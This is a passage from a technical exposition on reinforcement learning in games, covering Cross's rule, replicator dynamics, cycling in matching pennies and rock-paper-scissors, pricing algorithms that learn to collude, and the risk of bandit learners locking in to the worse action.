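| 0.001 | 0.035 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 0.0001 | 0.011 | 0.11 | 0.50 |

A standard deviation of 0.50 means that half the learners are at 0 and half at 1. The figures eventually approach zero down each column, where θ shrinks and time is fixed, as the theorem requires. They approach 0.50 along each row, where time grows and θ is fixed. The order of the two limits therefore matters, because taking θ to zero first leaves every learner at 0.5, while taking time to infinity first leaves every learner at 0 or 1, however small θ is.

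Norman met the same difficulty in his earlier results. For nearly equal actions, he had found that x is approximately normally distributed as long as θn stays below some fixed limit. For larger n he called the approximation useless, because every learner's x eventually approaches 0 or 1. This failure was a major reason he studied the diffusion.

Ianni (2012), in *Learning Strict Nash Equilibria through Reinforcement*, warns that the long-run behaviour of such learners may differ dramatically from the finite-time approximation, citing simulations from *Transient and asymptotic dynamics of reinforcement learning in games* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2007). Ianni studies a different rule, in which the step on trial n is roughly proportional to 1/n. The variance that trial n adds is then proportional to 1/n², so the total over all future trials is finite. If learning has gone on long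 enough and play is close to a strict equilibrium, where each player's action is the only best reply to the others, the replicator equation remains a good approximation forever with probability close to 1. Cross's rule gives no such guarantee, because its steps do not shrink with experience.

### A population of Cross learners

In *Reinforcement learning in population games*, Lahkar and Seymour (2013) analyse a population of learners who all follow Cross's rule. Each learner has its own choice probabilities, and its payoffs depend on what the others do. Describing the population requires the whole distribution of choice probabilities across learners, which follows what Lahkar and Seymour call the replicator continuity equation. The ordinary replicator equation is the special case in which all the learners start with the same probabilities.

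For two actions, let p(x, t) be the density of learners at x. In the simplest form of the equation, each learner moves at the speed the replicator equation gives for its own x, and the density changes accordingly:

∂p/∂t = −∂/∂x[dx(1 − x)p],

where d is again the payoff difference, except in the symbols for derivatives. If m is the average of x across the population and v its variance, the average changes at rate

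dm/dt = d[m(1 − m) − v].

Differences between learners therefore slow the population's average learning. Suppose half the learners start at 0.1 and half at 0.9, with the payoffs of the running example. Their average starts at 0.5 and reaches only 0.72 by t = 10, compared with 0.88 when everyone starts at 0.5. It rises more slowly because the learners at 0.9 have little left to learn and those at 0.1 rarely try the better action. An economist who saw only the average would underestimate how fast an individual at 0.5 learns.

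With three actions, unlike with two, the variance can change the direction in which the average moves, because the learners' probabilities may vary more for some actions than for others. Lahkar and Seymour show that in coordination games with three actions, where players do best by matching each other, the equilibrium the population reaches depends on how varied the learners were at the start.

They also give a game with two actions in which the population average approaches a mixed equilibrium while individual differences persist. At such an equilibrium both actions have the same expected payoff, so no learner's x changes on average, whatever its value. The population can then look as if everyone randomises in the same way, even though some members nearly always choose one action and others nearly always choose the other.

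### How researchers state the result today

Thomas Norman uses the theorem to study pricing algorithms that might learn to collude. In each of his trials, two firms compete for a long spell, and then the algorithms adjust. He therefore interprets the limit in terms of how much training the algorithms need before the replicator equation describes them well, and he keeps the condition that t is finite.

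Short statements of this result often leave out conditions. The 2025 paper *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* states that the path of Cross's rule converges to that of the replicator equation as the step size goes to zero, and refers to Börgers and Sarin for the proof. It does not mention that the result holds only over a finite time, so a reader could reasonably conclude that a slow learner follows the equation forever. It also does not specify the kind of convergence or limit payoffs to values between 0 and 1.

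In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) keeps more of the original. His version requires payoffs between 0 and 1, rescales time by the step size and limits the claim to "any fixed finite time horizon". It also applies to the whole path up to that horizon, whereas Thomas Norman's version concerns a single moment. However, Garrido-Merchán then interprets a rest point of the replicator equation as a training run that has converged. With two equally good actions, every value of x is a rest point, but a learner with a fixed step size leaves all of them except 0 and 1. The interpretation is safe only at rest points to which nearby learners return.

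Bauer, West and colleagues (2026) make this distinction explicit in *Mutation-bias learning*. They point out that Cross learners quickly leave the path of the replicator equation in games such as rock-paper-scissors, where the equation neither corrects small errors nor enlarges them. They also criticise analyses that feed a learner the expected payoff of each action instead of the payoff it received. Using expected payoffs removes the randomness from the learner's changes, which makes it easy to derive a differential equation from its rule. It is harder to prove that the randomness in real payoffs averages out. Bauer and colleagues prove this for a modified version of Cross's rule. They also prove that, even with a fixed step size, the modified rule keeps returning close to any equilibrium that is stable under its differential equation.

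## When several learners play a game

In most of the examples so far, each action's payoffs kept the same distribution while the learner learned. When two learners play a game against each other, each one's payoffs depend on choices the other is still adjusting. As Garrido-Merchán points out, a learner faces a fixed decision problem only while the other players don't change how they play. Cross's rule raises a learner's expected payoff in every fixed environment, but in a game, players who follow it can earn less and less.

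In *Experimental Analysis of a Duopoly Situation*, Suppes and Carlsmith (1962) gave students a game in which this happens. Two sellers of identical goods each charge a high price of 6 or a low price of 4. Buyers go to the cheaper seller first, but neither seller can supply more than six units per round. The table gives expected revenue, with seller 1's first in each cell.

| | Seller 2: high price | Seller 2: low price |
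|---|---|---|
| Seller 1: high price | 18, 18 | 9, 24 |
| Seller 1: low price | 24, 9 | 16, 16 |

A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each of a player's actions, so a Cross learner's current choice probabilities are a mixed strategy. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can raise their own expected payoff by changing only their own strategy. The equilibrium is strict if any such change would lower that player's payoff. In the pricing game, the only equilibrium is for both sellers to charge the low price. Both would earn more if they both charged the high price, but each could then gain 6 by undercutting the other. Game theorists call a game with this structure a prisoner's dilemma.

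### Two replicator equations at once

Let A_ij be player 1's payoff when player 1 chooses action i and player 2 chooses action j, and let B_ij be player 2's payoff. Their choice probabilities are x_i and y_j. Action i then earns player 1 an average of Σ_j A_ij y_j, which changes as player 2 learns. If both players follow Cross's rule, the replicator equations are

dx_i/dt = x_i(Σ_j A_ij y_j − ū_1)

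dy_j/dt = y_j(Σ_i B_ij x_i − ū_2),

where ū_1 and ū_2 are the two players' current average payoffs. The equations are coupled, because each player's probabilities appear in the other's equation. By Börgers and Sarin's theorem, learners with small steps stay close to the solution over any limited stretch of time.

An action is strictly dominated if some other action gives a higher payoff whatever the opponent does. The equations drive the probability of such an action toward zero, because the logarithm of the ratio between two actions' probabilities changes at a rate equal to the difference in their payoffs. In the pricing game, the largest possible revenue is 36 (six units at a price of 6), so dividing by 36 puts payoffs between 0 and 1. The low price then earns 6/36 more than the high price if the rival's price is high, and 7/36 more if it is low. A seller who starts at even odds charges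 the low price with probability between 0.965 and 0.980 by t = 20, which is 200 rounds with θ = 0.1. Each seller's expected revenue falls from 16.75 toward 16, because each keeps shifting toward the price that currently earns more, which lowers the other's revenue.

In these equations, a strict equilibrium attracts every solution that starts close enough to it, and Ianni cites a proof that no other rest point does. An equilibrium in which a player uses more than one action is never strict, because the actions in use all earn the same amount and the player loses nothing by changing the mix. Such an equilibrium therefore does not attract every nearby solution.

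If a game has several strict equilibria, which one the players reach depends on where they start. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning* (Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues, 2015) uses the stag hunt as an example. Two hunters each choose stag or hare. Hare always yields 3, while stag yields 4 if both choose it and 1 if only one does. The game has two strict equilibria, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare, and a third equilibrium where each hunts stag with probability 2/3.

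Hunters who start with the same probability of hunting stag end up hunting stag if that probability is above 2/3 and hare if it is below. If their starting probabilities x and y differ, the boundary between the two outcomes is the curve x²(1 − x) = y²(1 − y) with x ≠ y. For example, a hunter who starts at 0.5 needs a partner who starts above 0.81. If the partner starts lower, both end up hunting hare, although both would prefer stag.

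The equations also have rest points that are not equilibria. If both sellers always charge the high price, neither ever finds out what undercutting would earn, so nothing changes. For the same reason, every pair of actions played with certainty is a rest point in every game. A solution that starts with all actions at positive probability can converge to such a point only if the point is an equilibrium, but a pair of random learners can converge to one that is not.

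Hopkins and Posch (2003), in *Attainability of Boundary Points under Reinforcement Learning*, show that a proof can easily miss this. In their example, each player has one action that pays 2 and another that pays 1, whatever the other player does. If x and y are the players' probabilities of choosing the better action, the equations are dx/dt = x(1 − x) and dy/dt = y(1 − y), so every solution with both x and y above 0 leads to the better pair of actions. By a standard theorem, a random process whose steps shrink in proportion to 1/n converges to a point that attracts all solutions of its equation. But a solution that starts at x = 0 stays there, so the theorem does not apply. Hopkins and Posch point to a rule whose steps shrink this way but which settles on a worse action with positive probability. They credit Börgers and Sarin with showing that, with constant steps, play can converge to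 a pair of actions that is not a Nash equilibrium.

Cross's rule does not guarantee that players who have almost learned a strict equilibrium will reach it. Ianni considers this guarantee a basic requirement for a theory of learning.

### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the coins match and player 2 wins if they differ. Suppose a win pays 0.9 and a loss pays 0.1. The loser would always have done better by showing the other side, so no pair of single actions is an equilibrium. The only equilibrium is for both players to show heads with probability ½.

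Let x and y be the two players' probabilities of heads. Heads earns player 1 an average of 0.1 + 0.8y and tails earns 0.9 − 0.8y. The same calculation for player 2 gives

dx/dt = 0.8x(1 − x)(2y − 1)

dy/dt = 0.8y(1 − y)(1 − 2x).

If player 2 shows heads more than half the time, player 1 moves toward heads. Once player 1 shows heads more than half the time, player 2 moves toward tails, and player 1 eventually follows. Along any solution, the product

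P = x(1 − x)y(1 − y)

stays constant, because the two players' effects on it cancel. P is 1/16 at the equilibrium and 0 wherever either player is certain to choose one side. Each smaller positive value of P defines a closed curve around the equilibrium, and the players go round that curve forever. A small cycle takes about 15.7 units of time, or 1,570 rounds with θ = 0.01.

The players never settle, but their long-run averages match the equilibrium. The logarithm of x/(1 − x) changes at rate 0.8(2y − 1) and returns to its starting value after a full cycle, so y must average ½ over that cycle. By the same argument, x also averages ½.

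Real Cross learners do not stay on the curve. If they start exactly at the equilibrium with θ = 0.1 and both show heads, x rises to 0.545 and y to 0.505. The other three outcomes also move both players away from ½, one by 0.045 and the other by 0.005, even though the expected motion there is zero.

The same tendency exists everywhere inside the square of possible values of x and y. A payoff of u multiplies the probability of the unchosen action by 1 − θu, and the chosen action gains what the other loses. Averaging the new value of P over the four possible outcomes of a round gives exactly

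average new P = P(1 − 0.81θ²)(1 − 0.01θ²).

The average of P therefore shrinks by the same proportion every round, wherever the players start, so the players drift toward the edges of the square. With θ = 0.1, it halves every 84 rounds, about half the length of a small cycle. With θ = 0.01, it halves every 8,450 rounds, a little over five small cycles. Part of this outward drift comes from randomness. The rest arises because each step follows a straight line for a finite distance and so ends slightly outside the curve it started on.

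Bloembergen and colleagues simulated pairs of Cross learners with θ = 0.001 and found that the learners followed the replicator paths closely, including the cycles in matching pennies. In their version, a win has a payoff of 1 and a loss has a payoff of 0, so the average of P shrinks by a factor of 1 − θ² per round. At that step size, the average takes about 55 small cycles to halve. Their result is therefore consistent with an outward drift that only a much longer run would show.

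Near a corner of the square, the players can end up repeating the same pair of actions forever. Suppose each shows heads with probability 0.99 and θ is 0.1. Each time both show heads, player 1 wins 0.9 and becomes more likely to show heads again. Player 2 loses but still receives 0.1, so player 2 also becomes more likely to show heads. The probability that both show heads on every later round is about 0.33. If they do, player 2 earns 0.1 every round and never learns that tails would earn 0.9.

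This eventually happens in some corner with probability 1. Whatever the players' current choice probabilities, at least one of the four pairs of actions has a probability of at least a quarter, and the chance that they repeat it forever is always above some fixed positive minimum, possibly tiny. A process that always has at least that chance of settling will eventually settle. The replicator equation predicts endless cycles, but the learners it approximates end up repeating one pair of actions that is not an equilibrium.

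This result depends on the small payoff for losing. If a loss paid 0, the losing player's probabilities would not change, so that player would eventually show the other side and win. The players would still drift toward the edges, since P would still shrink on average, but they could not repeat one pair forever. Adding the same amount to every payoff can therefore determine whether the learners end up repeating one pair forever, even though it leaves the game and its replicator equations unchanged.

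Cycles can also occur when step sizes are not constant. In *Cycling in a stochastic learning algorithm for normal form games*, Posch (1997) studied a related rule in which players see only their own actions and payoffs. He proved that play cycles with positive probability in games with two actions per player and a mixed equilibrium.

Bauer and colleagues keep learners near a mixed equilibrium by adding a small term to Cross's rule. On each round, every choice probability x also moves toward a fixed value c by θM(c − x), where M sets the strength of the pull. In the matching pennies game above, with c = ½ and M = 0.05, the pull shrinks the distance from equilibrium by about 5 per cent per unit of time. Near the equilibrium, the pull balances the random outward drift at a typical distance of about 0.14 if θ is 0.01, or 0.045 if θ is 0.001.

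Because the pull keeps every action in use, the learners can never fully adopt a single best action, and they generally settle slightly away from the equilibrium. They also learn slowly. In simulations by Bauer and colleagues, the modified rule took about 500,000 rounds to settle in a lopsided version of matching pennies. In a three-player version, neither this rule nor three more complicated algorithms found the equilibrium.

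### Rock-paper-scissors

Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors pays 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0. At the only equilibrium, both players choose each action with probability 1/3. The replicator equations again conserve a product, this time of all six choice probabilities:

x₁x₂x₃y₁y₂y₃.

Player 1's three actions have mean payoffs that add up to 1.5, whatever player 2 does. The logarithm of x₁x₂x₃ therefore changes at rate 1.5 − 3ū_1, and that of y₁y₂y₃ at rate 1.5 − 3ū_2. The two players' payoffs always add up to 1, so these rates add up to zero and the product x₁x₂x₃y₁y₂y₃ stays constant. This product is 1/729 at the equilibrium and 0 when either player has dropped an action. If it starts between these values, the solution can't reach the equilibrium and neither player can drop an action.

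In matching pennies, two numbers describe the players, so one conserved quantity confines them to a curve. Rock-paper-scissors needs four numbers, two for each player, so one conserved quantity is no longer enough to do this. In *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics*, Falniowski and Mertikopoulos review proofs that solutions in zero-sum games keep returning close to their starting points, and that motion in rock-paper-scissors can be chaotic, meaning that small differences in the starting point can grow until the later course is unpredictable in practice.

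With small constant steps, Cross learners drift outward here too. On average, the product shrinks each round by a fraction between 2θ² and 2.75θ², depending on how often the players tie. At equilibrium the fraction is 2.5θ², so with θ = 0.01 the average halves in about 2,800 rounds. In a larger version of the game with nine actions, the modified rule proposed by Bauer and colleagues still approached the equilibrium, in about 900,000 rounds, whereas the three more complicated algorithms became unreliable.

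The product is conserved only if the payoffs balance exactly. In Shapley's game, which also has three actions per player, the players' payoffs do not add up to a constant. According to *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026), players in this game approach a stable cycle under many learning rules and under the replicator equation. The long-run prediction is then the cycle itself, and players return to it after small disturbances.

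People also produce cycles under some conditions. In *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013) had groups of eight play games of this type on a screen that continuously showed which actions were profitable. This gave players far more information than a Cross learner has. When players could adjust only slowly, the group's mix of actions cycled clearly, in the direction and at the speed that standard learning models predict. When they could switch instantly, the cycles were faster and more erratic. When they played in ordinary separate rounds, the cycles were weak or absent.

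### Experiments on pairs of people

Psychologists tested learning models in games long before this theory existed. Suppes and Atkinson studied people in pairs and trios and withheld much of the information a game theorist would expect them to have. Participants did not see the payoffs, and in some experiments did not know they were interacting with anyone. Suppes and Atkinson first thought of the experiments as a competition between learning theory and game theory, but decided to start with conditions close to those in which learning theory had already succeeded.

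Suppes and Atkinson used a version of stimulus sampling theory with very few elements, in which a player switches all at once from one response to another. The theory treats information that players receive about each other as a stimulus, like something a person sees or hears in a one-person experiment. Suppes and Atkinson argued that a substantial class of social situations can be explained without further concepts such as friendliness or group pressure. They also reported problems when the experiments closely resembled real games, such as when participants learned about the payoffs or played for money. The theory therefore worked best when players had very little information, which is also the situation Cross's rule describes.

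Suppes and Carlsmith tested a similar model with the pricing game. Twenty pairs of Stanford students played 200 rounds each. They knew the demand for the good and saw both sellers' revenues after every round. In half the pairs, the students also learned their rival's price, which made no clear difference to their behaviour.

Students were more likely to repeat a price the more they had just earned from it, consistent with Thorndike's law of effect. But the effect was small. In the first 100 rounds, each additional unit sold raised the fitted probability of repeating the low price by 0.008 and the high price by 0.011.

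The model predicted how often pairs of prices would follow one another:

| Prices in two successive rounds | Rounds | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both low, then both low | First 100 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Both low, then both low | Last 100 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Both high, then both high | First 100 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Both high, then both high | Last 100 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The large discrepancy in the last row comes mainly from one pair, who both kept the high price for about 40 rounds, while no other pair did so for more than a few. A statistical test rejected the model overall, although Suppes and Carlsmith note that with 2,000 observations in each half, such a test detects even small errors.

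Their model predicts that prices keep fluctuating at random, with stable long-run frequencies. Instead, the students charged the low price more and more often, and this trend was continuing when the experiment ended. The coupled replicator equations predict such a trend because the low price is dominant. Any theory in which people gradually work out that undercutting is profitable also predicts it, and these students knew enough about the market to work that out. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that people repeat rewarded choices than it is for any particular learning rule.

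### Games with many actions

Real conflicts often involve more than two or three actions. In *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2018) generated 1,000 games with 20 actions per player and random payoffs, and simulated six kinds of learner from 100 starting points in each game. One kind followed a Bush–Mosteller rule in which a payoff makes an action more likely only if it exceeds an aspiration level, which follows the learner's recent average payoff.

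To predict which games would prevent learners from settling, they imagined two players who take turns choosing the best reply to the other's last action. In matching pennies, player 2 answers heads with tails, player 1 switches to tails, player 2 goes back to heads, and so on without end. Such a loop is a best-reply cycle. In other games, the players reach a pair of actions that are best replies to each other, which is a Nash equilibrium in single actions. Some games contain both. If C is the number of actions per player that belong to cycles and n is the number of such equilibria, then

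predicted rate of failure to converge = C/(C + n).

A game with one equilibrium and one cycle involving two actions per player therefore has a predicted rate of 2/3.

This ratio accounted for more than 75 per cent of the variation in failure rates for each of the six kinds of learner when games were grouped by their pattern of cycles and equilibria. It overestimated how often the Bush–Mosteller learners failed to converge, but their failure rate rose with it. The prediction works for groups of games rather than individual ones. Some learners failed to converge even in games without cycles, partly because a second-best reply can have almost the same payoff as the best one.

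Best-reply cycles become common as games grow larger and more competitive. With 30 actions per player and unrelated payoffs, 84 per cent of random games contain at least one cycle, and 36 per cent have no equilibrium in which each player always plays the same action. With only 10 actions but a correlation of −0.7 between the players' payoffs, so that what helps one usually hurts the other, 97.3 per cent of games contain a cycle. Pangallo and colleagues conclude that equilibrium is usually an unrealistic assumption for complicated, competitive games. They leave open whether games that people design have a structure that makes cycles rare.

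The Bush–Mosteller learners in these simulations responded to the average payoff of each action, not to the payoff of a single round. This makes convergence easier to detect, but it removes the chance events that can stop a pair of learners at a point that isn't an equilibrium. In runs that did not converge, one action dominated and then gave way to another, and each period of dominance lasted much longer than the one before, so an observer who saw only part of a run could easily think the players had settled.

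### Pricing algorithms that learn by Cross's rule

Thomas Norman uses coupled Cross learners to ask whether pricing software could learn to collude without being instructed to. Each of two firms has a finite list of pricing rules, such as "charge the high price if both of us did so last time". On each trial, both firms pick a rule at random according to their choice probabilities, and the two rules compete over an unlimited number of rounds. Each firm then uses its profit to update its probabilities by Cross's rule. Norman suggests treating each trial as one simulation that a firm runs to train its algorithm before using it.

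Norman proved that a point where this learning can rest is a Bayes–Nash equilibrium if both firms start with every pricing rule at positive probability and the point remains a rest point as the step size goes to zero. Bayes–Nash equilibrium extends Nash equilibrium to firms that do not know each other's private costs and benefits. The proof does not show that the firms ever reach a rest point, or which equilibrium they would reach. Repeated competition usually has many equilibria, both collusive and competitive.

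Norman ran simulations to see which one the learners choose. In each round, both firms earn 0.4 if both charge the high price and 0.2 if both charge the low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 0.5 and the other earns 0.1. The firms choose among the 16 pricing rules that depend only on the two prices in the previous round. For each of three step sizes, Norman ran 100 simulations of 50,000 trials, starting with all the rules equally likely.

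With θ = 1, the firms often ended up with pairs of rules that were not equilibria, as learners with large steps can in matching pennies. With θ = 0.01, almost all the probability went to a single rule, grim trigger, which charges the high price until either firm charges the low price, then charges the low price forever. This threat makes undercutting unprofitable, so two firms that begin with high prices can sustain them.

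The collusion in these simulations was much weaker than the choice of rule suggests. Competition between two rules starts from randomly chosen prices, and grim trigger leads to high prices only if both starting prices are high. Two firms using it therefore earn 0.256 on average, just over a quarter of the way from the competitive profit of 0.2 to the fully collusive 0.4.

Norman also designed a tax that charges each firm for the effect of its pricing rule on its rival and on consumers. He proved that with small steps the tax brings Cross learners close to the socially best outcome with high probability, if a variety of pricing rules is better for society than uniformity. In the simulations with θ = 0.01, the tax moved most of the probability to always charging the low price, and the chance that both firms would choose grim trigger fell to 0.012. To set the tax, a regulator would need to know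 how each pricing rule affects others and observe how likely each firm is to use each rule. Norman suggests that a platform to which firms submit their algorithms could provide this information.

The model differs considerably from the software that sets prices in real markets. It has two firms, two prices and a memory of one round. Each update also requires the average profit from an entire period of competition, which a company could obtain in a simulation but not by changing its prices every day. Norman says the method would take too much computing to apply to the richer market in which Calvano and colleagues had found collusion. Their algorithms used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and deliberately tries alternatives, and colluded substantially even with three or four firms. Norman's simulations show that collusive rules can also emerge without estimates or deliberate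 exploration, but his theory does not yet explain why the learners favour these rules.

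## The chance of settling on the worse action, and how to lower it

The replicator equation always leads to the action with the higher fixed success rate, provided that action starts with a positive probability. A learner following the reward-inaction rule may instead settle permanently on the worse action. In the running example, with success probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the chance of this is about 1.6 per cent with a step size of 0.1 and about 20 per cent with a step size of 0.3.

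### How a learner gets stuck

Suppose θ is 0.3, x starts at 0.5, and action 2, the worse one, succeeds five times before action 1 succeeds once. Each success multiplies x by 0.7, so x falls to 0.35, 0.245, 0.17, 0.12 and 0.084. The learner now tries action 1 on only one trial in twelve. On the next trial, x falls again with probability 0.37 and rises with probability 0.05.

The average change is still positive, at 0.0046, because a rise would take x from 0.084 to 0.36, while a fall would take it only to 0.059. The replicator equation follows this average and brings x back to 0.5 in about 40 trials. Most real learners in this position never get the lucky rise that the average depends on, and about 78 per cent settle on action 2.

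Only a success with action 1 can raise x, so failures of action 2 don't help. The learner exploits action 2 before it has enough evidence that action 2 is better, and the more often it chooses action 2, the less evidence it collects about action 1.

Random variation often prevents a process from staying at an unstable point. Here, however, the variance of one change in x is θ²x(1 − x)(0.6 − 0.2x), which shrinks to zero as x approaches the unstable point at 0. Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès (2004), in *When Can the Two-Armed Bandit Algorithm Be Trusted?*, call this a "noiseless trap". The usual proofs that random processes avoid unstable points assume some noise at those points, so they do not apply to this rule.

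### Bounds on the chance of lock-in

Lamberton and colleagues describe the learner as the owner of a fund who divides it between two traders, A and B. Each day the owner checks one trader, chosen with probability equal to that trader's share, and increases the share if the day's result was outstanding. Let p_A and p_B be the probabilities of an outstanding result, with p_A the larger, and let x be trader A's initial share. With a constant step size θ, the probability that B ends up with the whole fund is at least

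(1 − x)^(1/(p_Bθ))

and at most

2p_Aθ(1/x − 1)/((p_A − p_B)(1 − θ)²).

The lower bound comes from learners that never choose the better action even once. Such a learner's x can only fall, and each success of the worse action multiplies it by 1 − θ. The probability of never choosing the better action is the product of 1 − x over all trials, with x shrinking along the way. To find a lower bound for the average of this product, Lamberton and colleagues take logarithms and use Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a product is at least the exponential of its average logarithm. The learner spends an average of 1/p_B trials at each value of x before the next success, so the average logarithm is

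(1/p_B)[ln(1 − x) + ln(1 − x(1 − θ)) + ln(1 − x(1 − θ)²) + …].

Expanding each logarithm as a power series and adding up the terms shows that this is at least ln(1 − x)/(p_Bθ), which gives the bound. The sum is finite because x shrinks geometrically, so some learners will never try the better action, however small θ is.

The upper bound goes to zero with θ, so small steps make lock-in rare. But the two bounds are too far apart to give a useful estimate in the running example. With θ = 0.1, the probability is between 0.00000003 and 0.74. With θ = 0.3, the lower bound is 0.003 and the upper bound is 3.7, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The lower bound is so small because most learners that lock in do try action 1 several times first.

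### How often it happens in the running example

Let w(x) be the probability that a learner now at x ends up always choosing action 2. This probability must equal its own average after the next change in x, so

[0.6x + 0.4(1 − x)]w(x) = 0.6x·w(x + θ(1 − x)) + 0.4(1 − x)·w(x − θx),

with w(0) = 1 and w(1) = 0. Mosteller and Tatsuoka (1960), in *Ultimate Choice between two Attractive Goals*, studied an equation of this kind for learners who find both choices rewarding. They described several ways to approximate the solution, and used results that Bush and Ray Twery had calculated on the Illiac, an early computer.

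The diffusion approximation replaces the actual jumps of x with a continuous random path that has the same average change and variance. It keeps the first two terms when w is expanded around x:

0.2θx(1 − x)w′ + ½θ²x(1 − x)(0.6 − 0.2x)w″ = 0.

Both terms contain θx(1 − x). Dividing it out leaves

w″/w′ = −2/(θ(3 − x)),

so w′ is proportional to (3 − x)^(2/θ). Integrating once more and using the values at 0 and 1 gives

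w(x) = [(3 − x)^k − 2^k]/(3^k − 2^k), with k = 1 + 2/θ.

From x = 0.5, the formula gives 2.2 per cent for θ = 0.1 and 21 per cent for θ = 0.3.

A comparison with an exponential function provides a check. The quantity e^(−cx/θ) is 1 for a learner stuck at x = 0 and close to 0 for one at x = 1. If c is 0.76, its average across learners never rises from one trial to the next, so only a limited share of them can end at 0. If c is 0.875, the average never falls, which sets a minimum share. For learners that start at 0.5, the chance of lock-in must therefore lie between

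1/(1 + e^(0.875/(2θ))) and 1/(1 + e^(0.76/(2θ))).

These limits are 1.2 and 2.2 per cent for θ = 0.1, and 19 and 22 per cent for θ = 0.3. A numerical solution of the original equation gives 1.6 and 20 per cent respectively. The diffusion approximation is therefore good for θ = 0.3 but about a third too high for θ = 0.1. Its relative error grows as θ shrinks because w then changes by a large factor over a single jump, and two terms of the expansion no longer describe it well.

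The chance of lock-in also determines the average number of switches between actions, which Norman's approximation for small steps puts at 50 for θ = 0.1. The learner switches from one trial to the next with probability (2 − θ)x(1 − x), which is always the same multiple of the expected motion. Adding up over all trials gives the exact figure:

average number of switches = (2 − θ)(P − x)/(0.2θ),

where P is the probability of settling on action 1 and x is the starting value. This is about 46 for θ = 0.1 but only about 8 for θ = 0.3, so a learner with large steps compares the actions far less before it commits.

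### Speed against safety

The next table shows how a smaller step slows learning and affects regret. The third column gives the number of trials for x to rise from 0.5 to 0.99 under the replicator equation. The last two columns give the approximate regret, measured as successes lost to slow learning and lock-in.

| θ | Chance of lock-in | Trials to reach 0.99 | Regret, 1,000 trials | Regret, 10,000 trials |
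|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20% | 77 | 45 | 410 |
| 0.2 | 11% | 115 | 25 | 230 |
| 0.1 | 1.6% | 230 | 10 | 40 |
| 0.05 | 0.02% | 460 | 15 | 15 |

Halving θ doubles the time needed to learn but reduces the chance of lock-in by a much larger factor, more than 60 when θ goes from 0.1 to 0.05. Of the four step sizes, 0.1 is best over 1,000 trials and 0.05 is best over 10,000, because permanent lock-in on the worse action loses more payoff over a longer run.

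The right step size also depends on the success probabilities, which the learner doesn't know. If they are 0.505 and 0.495, a learner with θ = 0.1 settles on the worse action 45 per cent of the time. Reducing the risk to about 2 per cent requires a step size of about 0.005. Under the replicator equation, the probability of choosing the better action then takes about 92,000 trials to reach 0.99. Settling on the worse action lowers the chance of success by only 0.01 per trial, but the loss continues for as long as the learner repeats that action.

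A low starting probability for the best action also increases the risk. Suppose one of ten actions succeeds with probability 0.6 and the other nine with probability 0.4, and the learner starts by choosing each equally often. Success with any of the nine has the same effect on the best action's probability, so the calculation for two actions still applies, with x starting at 0.1. Even with θ = 0.1, the learner has about a 43 per cent chance of never settling on the best action.

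### Steps that shrink with experience

A learner can take large steps at first and smaller ones later. Lamberton and colleagues analysed the schedule θ_n = C/(n + C), where n is the trial number and C is a positive constant. They call a rule infallible if, from any starting probability above 0, it settles on the better action with probability 1. With this schedule, the reward-inaction rule is infallible exactly when C is at most 1/p_B. In the running example, p_B is 0.4, so C can be at most 2.5.

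The limit comes from considering a learner that has chosen only the worse action so far. Its step sizes over n trials add up to about C ln n, and a share p_B of those trials are successes that lower x, the probability of choosing the better action. This makes x roughly proportional to n^(−Cp_B). The sum of x over all future trials is the expected number of chances to try the better action. If Cp_B is above 1, the sum is finite and the learner may never try the better action; otherwise, the sum is infinite and the learner is certain to try it eventually.

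Returning to the better action does not by itself prevent x from converging to 0. To complete the proof, Lamberton and colleagues compare the learner with a second learner whose two actions both succeed with probability p_B. If both learners use the same random numbers, the first learner's x is always at least as high as the second's. They show that the second learner's x does not converge to 0, so the first learner's x cannot either.

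Steps that shrink more slowly than this don't remove the risk. With θ_n proportional to 1/√n, for example, the learner can still lock in to the worse action as long as that action has any chance of success. If the steps shrink so fast that their sum is finite, x can stop between 0 and 1 before the learner has found out which action is better.

Because the learner does not know p_B, it cannot calculate the limit 1/p_B. Setting C = 1 is always safe, since no success probability exceeds 1, but learning can then be extremely slow. In the running example, the replicator equation with C = 1 takes more than ten billion trials to raise x from 0.5 to 0.99. With C = 2.5, the largest safe value, it takes about 30,000. If the success probabilities are 0.505 and 0.495 and C is 1, a million trials raise x only from 0.5 to 0.53.

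Lamberton and Pagès, in *How fast is the bandit?*, found that learners with the same C can approach the better action at two speeds. For some, the probability of error, 1 − x, shrinks like n^(−C(p_A − p_B)), the same rate as in the replicator equation. Others stop choosing the worse action after some trial, so every later success lowers 1 − x, and it shrinks much faster, like n^(−Cp_A). In the running example with C = 2, both speeds occur with positive probability, and the exponents are −0.4 and −1.2. When C is at most 1/p_A, here 1.67, only the slow speed occurs, so C = 1 always leads to slow learning.

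Raising C speeds up learning until C exceeds 1/p_B, at which point the learner can lock in to the worse action. A learner can avoid this risk and still be certain to converge at the fast rate only if the better action succeeds at least twice as often as the worse one. With success probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3, for example, any C between 2 and 3.33 would work, but choosing such a value requires knowing the probabilities.

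The guarantee does not require payoffs to be independent from trial to trial. In *On Ergodic Two-Armed Bandits*, Tarrès and Vandekerkhove (2012) prove that the rule still settles on the better action when the sequences of successes and failures are fixed before the learner starts. The same condition on the steps applies, and in addition the steps must never increase and each action's success frequency must converge quickly enough. This result covers many cases in which good and bad periods come in runs, but not a lasting switch in which action is better. A learner with shrinking steps would respond very slowly to such a switch, because each new outcome has less effect than the one before.

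Shrinking steps also require slightly more memory, because the learner must know how many trials have passed as well as its current x.

### The connection with Pólya's urn

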